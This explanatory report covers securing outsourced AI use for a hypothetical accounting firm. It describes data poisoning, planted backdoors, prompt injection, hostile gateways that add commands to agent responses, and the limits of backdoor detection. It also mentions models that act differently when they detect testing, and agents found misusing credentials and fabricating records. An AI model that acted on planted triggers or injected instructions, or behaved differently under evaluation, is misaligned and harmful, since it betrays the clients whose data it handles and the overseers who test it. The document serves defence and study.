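# Securing AI systems against poisoned data, hidden model flaws and leaks of client data

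## Background: where client data goes when a model is run by someone else

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most organisations send their text to a model that another company runs. That company is the provider, and the organisation is its customer. Some of the text is client data, which is information that the customer holds about or for its own clients and has a duty to protect.

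A customer that sends client data to a provider takes on three risks. Someone may have corrupted the model by planting harmful material in the data it learns from or looks up, which security researchers call data poisoning. The model may have faults that no test has found, since it is too complex to check in full. And the client data may leak, or the provider may reuse it for its own purposes.

A hypothetical accounting firm with 12,000 client files wants summaries of tax letters. Its software would request them through the model provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's programs send requests to another's. The firm also wants an assistant that can search the client files and send email, and a classifier (a model that sorts new cases into categories) fine-tuned on its past cases.

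### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network an example, comparing the output with the target, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating the process.

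In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, most of it from the web. According to Bengio and colleagues, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers filter the collection and remove duplicates, but they cannot read it all. Anyone who publishes on the web can therefore put text where a developer may collect it.

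Fine-tuning is further training, done afterwards, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a model that answers questions and declines some requests. Customers use it too. The firm would supply several years of past cases, each with the category its accountants chose, and the training program would adjust the weights until the model sorted the cases the same way.

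Training on client cases changes the model's weights, which can even store some passages word for word (memorisation). Deleting the original files does not undo this. Removing a record's influence exactly means retraining the model from scratch or from an earlier saved version, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

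### How a model is used

Using a finished model does not change its weights. The model receives a prompt, which is everything it reads for one request, and produces a response. A tax letter in a prompt affects only the response to that prompt. The letter becomes training data only if the provider later adds it to a training set, which a no-training clause in the contract would forbid.

The prompt usually holds much more than the user typed. The customer's software adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and often passages from a document store, a searchable collection of the customer's own files. When an accountant asks the assistant about a client's pension contributions, the software searches the store, copies the best-matching passages into the prompt and sends everything to the model. Keyur Ajmera, chief information officer of the software company Boomi, says in TechTarget's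 *Who owns your AI data?* that most enterprise data now reaches models this way and that almost nobody governs it. This is one executive's impression, but a firm clearly has this gap if its policy covers only what staff may type into a chat window.

Tools let a model take actions, although the model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a structured command, such as "send this message to this address", which the customer's software carries out. The software then puts the result into the next prompt and asks the model what to do next. A system that runs in this loop is an agent.

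All of this material reaches the model through one channel, so instructions and data arrive mixed together. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language models to this mixing, because an attacker who can write the data can slip in instructions. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions hidden in what it reads, against its user's interest.

The firm's projects therefore leave client data in different places. A letter sent to be summarized passes through the provider's systems and may leave copies there. The assistant needs all 12,000 files to stay stored on the firm's machines or the provider's. The classifier's weights hold information from past cases for as long as anyone keeps the classifier.

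### The path of one letter

Suppose a client forwards a letter from the tax authority questioning some deductions. The letter gives the client's name, tax number and income for two years.

An employee opens the letter in the firm's software and asks for a summary. So far, the people who can read, alter or keep the letter are those the firm already has to consider: the employee, colleagues with access to the file, the system administrators, and anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. The sender could also have tampered with it, since a document from outside can contain hidden text that employees don't see but the model will read with the rest.

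The firm's software builds the prompt and may log it. Sebastian Arriada, chief information officer of the technology company Globant, told TechTarget that most organisations cannot answer "who sent what to which model yesterday". Without a record of what was sent, an investigator has little to start from when a client asks whether their letter was part of a leak.

Many customers connect to model providers through a gateway, or router, which is software that holds the access keys, tracks spending and forwards each request to one of several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the prompt, the response and everything the tools send or receive exist inside the gateway as plain text. Whoever operates the gateway can read and keep this data, and can change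 it on its way to or from the provider.

The customer would not notice if a response were altered on its way from the model. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model, so the firm cannot check whether a response is the one the model produced. To look for abuse, they tested 28 gateways bought from online storefronts and 400 free ones collected from public communities. Nine gateways, eight of them free, injected malicious code. Seventeen touched cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted, and one drained cryptocurrency from a planted key. An accounting firm is unlikely to use gateways from these sources, and the counts don't show how common such abuse is among commercial gateways under contract.

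Running the gateway in-house removes the outside operator, but the software's supply chain remains a risk. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteLLM as the dominant open-source gateway and reports more than 240 million downloads from one public registry. In March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the index programmers use to install Python packages, and these harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

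Fu and colleagues also tested what happens after an altered response arrives. They kept the provider honest and put a hostile gateway in front of four coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands. Each response contained an explanation for a person to read and commands for the software to execute. In one of their four methods, the gateway added a command of the attacker's choosing and left the rest of the response unchanged. The model's own commands still ran, so the explanation remained true but didn't mention the added command. Across 400 malicious samples and all four methods, the agents' defence success rate was 0% unless the researchers added protections, which helped only in part. The firm's assistant would execute commands in the same way as these coding agents. An accountant could read an accurate summary while an added "send" command mailed the client's file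 elsewhere.

A gateway can also benefit the customer. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, told TechTarget about a gateway that sorts work by how sensitive its data is and keeps regulated material on models inside the client's own perimeter.

**The provider's servers.** OpenAI encrypts content in storage and in transit, both from the customer and to its own service providers. This protects the letter from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider's machines must decrypt it before a model can process it. The network company Cloudflare, an OpenAI subcontractor, decrypts requests even earlier when they arrive at OpenAI's American and European regional addresses. From here on, anyone who controls the provider's systems could in principle read the letter or change the response.

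**Caches, logs and stored files.** The letter can now exist in several copies, each with its own purpose:

- A cache holds intermediate results computed from the prompt, so that the provider need not repeat the work when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI may store these in encrypted form on the machines that run the model, for up to 24 hours.
- Abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI keeps by default for most API functions, may contain prompts and responses as well as the verdicts of its automatic classifiers.
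- Some functions save the exchange itself so that the customer can return to it.
- Uploaded files, hosted document stores and fine-tuning jobs stay until the customer deletes them.

The firm's assistant and classifier could lean heavily on that last item, while a summary need not touch it.

**Reviewers and outside tools.** Software does the routine checking, but people may review some content. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, even for customers with its strictest retention settings. It also reserves the right, after notifying the customer, to have staff review flagged content from particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A tax letter should rarely trigger either kind of review. More commonly, data leaves when the assistant calls a third party's service as a tool. The data then goes to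 that party and falls under its retention policy.

The summary, which is also client data, returns through the same intermediaries, and each can do to it whatever it could do to the letter. If the firm files the summary in the document store, a false sentence in it can end up in next year's prompts.

### The attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it or read from it. An attack on integrity makes the model do the wrong thing, such as misstating a deadline or sending an email that nobody requested. An attack on confidentiality delivers data to the wrong party. The firm needs to address each separately, because a provider can keep client data confidential while running a poisoned model, or run a sound model and still leak data through its logs.

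Attacks also differ in when they happen. To attack during training, someone must gain access to the data or the weights before the firm sends any requests. Once the model is in use, an attacker may need only to send it questions or write a document that it will process.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in much the same way, though they write "privacy" where most security specialists write "confidentiality". They add two further goals, disrupting a service and bypassing restrictions on harmful output, which matter less for client data. The table below lists the main entries for the firm. Its last two rows cover ordinary attacks on computer systems, which the taxonomy leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

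| Attack (NISTAML number) | When | What the attacker needs | What it damages | How it could reach the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (.013), including targeted poisoning (.024) | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity | Planted web pages in the provider's pretraining data, or a falsified case among the classifier's examples |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Training, then a trigger during use | Control of some training data and of a later prompt | Integrity, confidentiality | The classifier marks any case as low-risk if it contains a certain phrase |
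| Model poisoning (.051) | Training | Control of the weights before the customer gets them | Integrity | The firm downloads a tampered model as the basis for its classifier |
| Direct prompt injection (.018) | Use | Ability to question the model | Integrity, confidentiality | A user talks the assistant into opening another team's files |
| Prompt extraction (.035) | Use | Ability to question the model | Confidentiality | A user obtains the assistant's standing instructions |
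| Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Use | Control of something the model reads | Integrity, confidentiality | Hidden text in a letter changes its summary |
| Compromising connected resources (.039) | Use | Control of something the model reads | Confidentiality | Hidden text makes the assistant email a client file to an outsider |
| Leaking information from user interactions (.036) | Use | Control of something the model reads | Confidentiality | Hidden text makes the assistant coax details out of an employee and pass them on |
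| Data extraction (.038) | Use | Ability to question the model | Confidentiality | A user gets the fine-tuned model to output past cases |
| Membership inference (.033) | Use | Ability to question the model | Confidentiality | Someone works out that a particular client's case was in the training data |
| Interception at the gateway (outside the taxonomy) | Use | Control of the gateway | Integrity, confidentiality | The operator copies letters or adds commands to responses |
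| Theft of stored copies (outside the taxonomy) | Use | Access to logs, files or accounts | Confidentiality | An intruder reads prompts in the provider's logs or the firm's own |

A poisoned document store is hard to place in this scheme. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker changes what the model looks up and leaves the weights alone. It is also data poisoning in the wider sense of that term, so a firm that searches its risk register for only one of the two terms may miss it. The scheme's numbers may also change. The March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026, but NIST's web page for it carried a notice of an error, awaiting correction, on the page where the index of attacks begins.

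The same attack does more damage in some of the firm's projects than in others. An employee may catch a false summary on a screen, but an email can't be taken back once it is sent. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that defences designed for models that only answer do not carry over cleanly to systems that fetch data and act on it. Their review draws on representative cases and does not measure how much protection is lost, but the table supports their argument for this firm. Without a document store to search or an email tool to call, the assistant could not send a client's file to anyone.

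Two of the firm's worries involve no attacker. A provider may train on customer data because the contract allows it, and a model may misread a tax table because it is inaccurate, a failure the taxonomy doesn't cover. For the attacks it does cover, Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers adopt many defences because those defences appear to work in practice. Designers of modern encryption can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

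## Judging what tests of a complex model can show

Without a proof of security, the firm has to test a model itself or rely on the provider's tests. Software companies have decades of experience with testing, but learned models lack much of what makes software tests informative.

The firm's payroll program has an exact specification. The tax threshold is a number in a table, and a programmer wrote the rule that applies it, so a tester can try incomes just above and just below the threshold. If an answer is wrong, someone finds the faulty line, corrects it and reruns the tests. Summaries of a tax letter can't be specified this way, because two accountants would write different summaries that were both good, and nobody can list in advance every way a summary could mislead.

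Reviewers can't trace a model's flaw to a faulty line of code, because the rules a model follows come from training and nobody writes them. This is why people in the field call models "grown, not built". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early researchers hoped to match each artificial neuron to one concept, such as cats, but found nothing of the kind among millions of neurons and trillions of connections. Someone who has the weights can see every number in the model and still not know what it will do.

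For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris gave models a harmless backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The models switched from English to French or German whenever a fixed sequence appeared in the prompt. Some internal patterns of activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns did stop it. Someone trying to repair a model could therefore disable the patterns that react to the trigger and still leave the backdoor in place.

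The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran TrojAI, a programme on backdoors, from 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts such as "cows stand on grass". Similarly, the firm's classifier could learn to treat letters from one tax office as low-risk because most past ones were.

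### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests at random from the same pool as the real ones. The chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million requests. Testing one letter from each of the 12,000 client files would lower the bound to 0.025%, or 250 in a million, if none failed. A bound of one in a million would require three million tests without a failure and a reliable way to mark each one. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but these tests cannot show whether it is.

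The bound also depends on how the firm chose its tests. If 3,000 letters follow the same template, they are closer to one test than to 3,000. If they all come from individual taxpayers, they provide no evidence about letters to partnerships. The results also apply only to the model the firm tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so the firm's count restarts at zero when its provider switches models.

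Some models can detect that they are being tested and respond differently, so tests may make them look safer or less safe than they are in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that such scores are more useful for choosing between two models than for predicting how often either will fail.

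OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures, changing the task after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it can't measure how often models fail, because the agents deliberately look for failures.

### Why random tests miss a planted trigger

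The 3/*n* rule does not hold when an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and a backdoor responds to one sequence of three tokens. There are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences. A million random prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion of them, so the chance that the test run includes the trigger is about 1 in 125,000.

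Because real letters are not random strings, an attacker can pick a phrase that no real letter would contain. The model then never fails on ordinary letters, so the clean test result is correct, but it is useless because the model fails every time the attacker puts the phrase in a letter. A poisoned model can score normally on public benchmarks for the same reason.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

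In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no practical search can find a backdoor hidden in a model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company could keep a secret way of getting any application approved, then sell applicants advice on which digits to change. The accounting firm would be in the bank's position if it hired someone to train its case classifier.

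The first construction uses digital signatures. The trainer creates a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The trainer then builds a signature check into the classifier. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the normal answer. An attacker with the secret key can write a valid signature into minor details of an input, such as the last digits of an amount, and the check then overrides the normal answer.

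The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, a backdoor can be added to any classifier so that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access) cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. An inspector with the weights couldn't find such an input either, but might notice the backdoor's signature check, since the researchers don't try to hide it.

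They also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models. Here the inspector has white-box access, meaning the full weights, and the training data as well. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden periodic relationship to a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which changes the sign of each term and flips the answer.

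To detect this backdoor, an inspector would have to tell the doctored random numbers from genuine ones. That is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in an arbitrary lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), a standard problem that no one knows how to solve efficiently. This backdoor is weaker than the signature version in one way, because anyone who sees one doctored input can work out how to doctor others.

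The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in late November 2026, when Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption. Researchers who reviewed the attack told NPR that running it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The attack concerns "structured" lattices, and the backdoor proof relies on something closer to unstructured ones. Three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. The signature construction works with almost any signature scheme, so an attacker could replace a broken scheme with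 another.

The theorem concerns only classifiers, and the white-box proofs cover only simple networks whose random starting values survive training. Large language models go through long training that changes all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would persist through that training. The result also doesn't show how often anyone plants backdoors. But a firm shouldn't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model will clean it, because they also prove that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves its weights unchanged.

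### Later replies to the theorem

The attacker in these proofs controls the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position. The paper considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. In that case the training program has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails.

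Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Kaneko's result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but these are hard to get and usually come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident.

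In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and Shafer (2024) asked when a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. For some functions, the answer at one point can be computed from the answers at random points. If *f* is linear, for example, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any random *r*. A defender can therefore query the model at *x* + *r* and *r*, without showing it *x*, the input that the attacker prepared. One of their methods provably removes every backdoor with only black-box access, provided the correct answers lie close to a function with a particular mathematical structure, which they call "Fourier-heavy". Nobody has shown that summarising tax letters has a structure like this.

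A simpler defence in the 2022 paper averages a classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This prevents a small hidden change to the input from greatly affecting the result, whoever trained the model. It does not stop larger changes, and averaging over a wider range of alterations makes the classifier less accurate. The method also works better on numbers, such as loan amounts, than on text.

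### What looking inside a model adds

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes internally. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as it runs. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

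Even incomplete tools for interpreting models have proved useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Auditors can then discount the affected test results.

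Some researchers are much more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, which would revive the hope of matching neurons to concepts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the work important but some of the reaction overblown. Even if the estimate holds, a list of what most neurons mainly do could easily omit a rule triggered by one rare phrase.

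Finding backdoors is a narrower task, and researchers have reported better results for it. The detector in *EntropyScan* (2026) checks models that read images and text for disturbed attention patterns, which govern how parts of an input influence one another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes left by fine-tuning with those in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs no access to the weights. The researchers fed each output back in as the next prompt, watched for the backdoor to appear, and compared this with repeating one prompt.

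| Detector | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EntropyScan* | 96 backdoored and 96 clean models | 97.3% | None |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 suspect models and 6 clean ones | Every backdoored model | 2 of 6 clean models; none after a correction |
| *Output-to-Input Loops*, feeding outputs back | Six language models | Trigger found in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 clean rounds |
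| *Output-to-Input Loops*, repeating one prompt | The same six | Trigger found in 0.83% of rounds | 0 in 1,200 clean rounds |

The 3/*n* rule also applies to detectors. A detector that raises no false alarms on 96 clean models could still have a false alarm rate of about 3%. Suppose one in every 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor. At that rate, a firm that scanned 1,000 models might flag the bad one along with about 30 good ones. If a detector raises no false alarms on only six clean models, the exact formula allows a false alarm rate of up to 39%. The two false alarms in the table came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. A firm scanning a stranger's model rarely knows such settings.

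Detectors also differ in what the user must already know. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on 40 backdoored language models. The best probe for each backdoor scored a triggered prompt above a clean one 93.5% of the time on average. The figure fell to 86.5% when the attacker's chosen response could appear anywhere after the trigger. The researchers needed examples containing the trigger to train the probes, so the result applies only to known backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes trained without examples of the trigger that scored above 99% on deliberately backdoored models.

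The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also works without knowing the trigger. It gets a model to output memorised pieces of its poisoned training data, then looks for recurring fragments that might be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. It has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that a model can be made to output its poisoned data, using a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

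Finding a working trigger therefore shows that the model has a backdoor, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is clean. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly wrote that interpretability in general may demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Most of these detection methods also need the model's weights, which providers normally keep private. The firm could scan an open model that it downloads for its classifier. For the hosted assistant, the firm can only ask the provider which checks it ran and how many clean models it used to measure false alarms.

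### Putting verified limits around an unverified model

Engineers have long relied on things they could not fully explain. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which people used well before thermodynamics explained them. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. On this view, if the firm can verify the limits on what the model can do, it doesn't need to verify the model itself.

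The case for enforcing a rule outside the model is strong when the firm can state the harm as a forbidden action. For example, the software that sends the assistant's emails can check each recipient against the address on the client's file and block any email to a different address. A programmer can specify that rule exactly, test its edge cases and correct it in one place. Even if the model contained a backdoor that no efficient test could find, the software would still block an email sending the file to a stranger. The rule has to be in ordinary code, because a system prompt telling the assistant to email only clients is more input to the unverified model.

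Such limits can easily be too loose. An email to one client with another client's file attached would pass the address check, so the firm must also restrict which files the assistant can open while working on a case. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on where models and data come from with filtering and monitoring during use, rather than relying on any single safeguard.

The argument is weaker where the harm lies in the content, because an address check can't detect a wrong deadline in a summary. The firm has to rely on its sample of test letters for that. Even if 3,000 of them produced no bad summaries, a partner still has to decide whether up to one bad summary in a thousand is acceptable. The partner may well accept that rate if an accountant reads the original letter before acting, and reject it if the summary goes straight to the client.

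## Estimating the risk that a provider's training data was poisoned

Because tests can easily miss a backdoor, the firm also needs some idea of how likely it is that someone planted one. An attacker with no access to the provider's systems can still publish text on the web and hope that the provider trains on it. For this to harm the firm, the text must enter the training set, the model must learn the backdoor from it, the backdoor must survive the provider's later training, and the trigger must appear in one of the firm's prompts. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded:

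P(harm) = P(enters) × P(learned) × P(survives) × P(triggered)

The firm can't fill in these numbers for a hosted model. Researchers have studied the first three on their own datasets and models, and their results give some idea of which steps are likely to stop an attacker.

### How planted text enters a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two cheap ways to do it.

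Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it. Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served nothing harmful, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time.

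The other method exploited the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the program that makes them copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring any limits or bans on the attacker's accounts. The median for the other languages they checked was 8.2%.

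Both methods have remedies. Dataset publishers can list a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets now include these hashes, but harmless changes to a file also fail the check. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot until moderators have caught the bad edits. Neither remedy helps with ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original to compare against.

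Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and many of them let strangers post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Working only with saved copies of pages that had comments, they replaced the real comments with poisoned ones of about 37 words, then applied the filters used to build the open dataset Dolma 3.

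| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic quality check | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

For comparison, the whole of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to plant 250 poisoned documents. But most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. On the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts. That might take many more attempts, since some sites block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page.

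The risk depends on how the poison is delivered as well as how much of it there is. Graf and colleagues found that poison in automated adverts would not reach the training data, because the text that a crawler saves doesn't include the advert's content. They also tested having a model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

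These percentages all come from one crawl and one set of filters, and a commercial provider's filters could be stricter. Still, a provider that trains on the open web should assume that some planted text gets into its training data.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

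The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights (also called parameters). Half of the 72 models, including all those of the two larger sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half were of the two smaller sizes and were trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

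The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

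The same pattern appeared both with a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German, and in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack works) above 80%, whether the full set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The firm's classifier will learn from a set roughly in this size range, so having many genuine cases would not by itself protect it from a few dozen poisoned ones.

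Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. It says an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. That was a fair point in 2025, but Graf and colleagues have since weakened it by showing that comments are a plausible way to get text into the training set.

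### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in models trained only to predict text, and the fine-tuning that providers do afterwards could remove it. They tested a simplified version of this later training on the German-switching backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Longer training on such examples brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

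These results may be too encouraging, because the training examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A provider that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose its examples so well.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which the later training was clean but not aimed at the backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of that text in the main experiment. The models then learned from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from rewards for completing tasks correctly. This turned each model into a command-line agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. Since the attacker could rewrite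 the script at any time, the same backdoor could serve many purposes.

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Demonstration documents imitate chat transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Declaration documents are ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software update, that states the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

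They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's own staff would supply while working.

| Trigger | Poison design | Worked at least once in 32 attempts | Worked on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | Declaration | 92.7% | 50.9% |
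| Ordinary file path | Demonstration | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Planted rare string | Declaration | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Planted rare string | Demonstration | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-weight model, measured after all later training. For the 32-attempt measure, the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because the agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column is the better guide for a single request.

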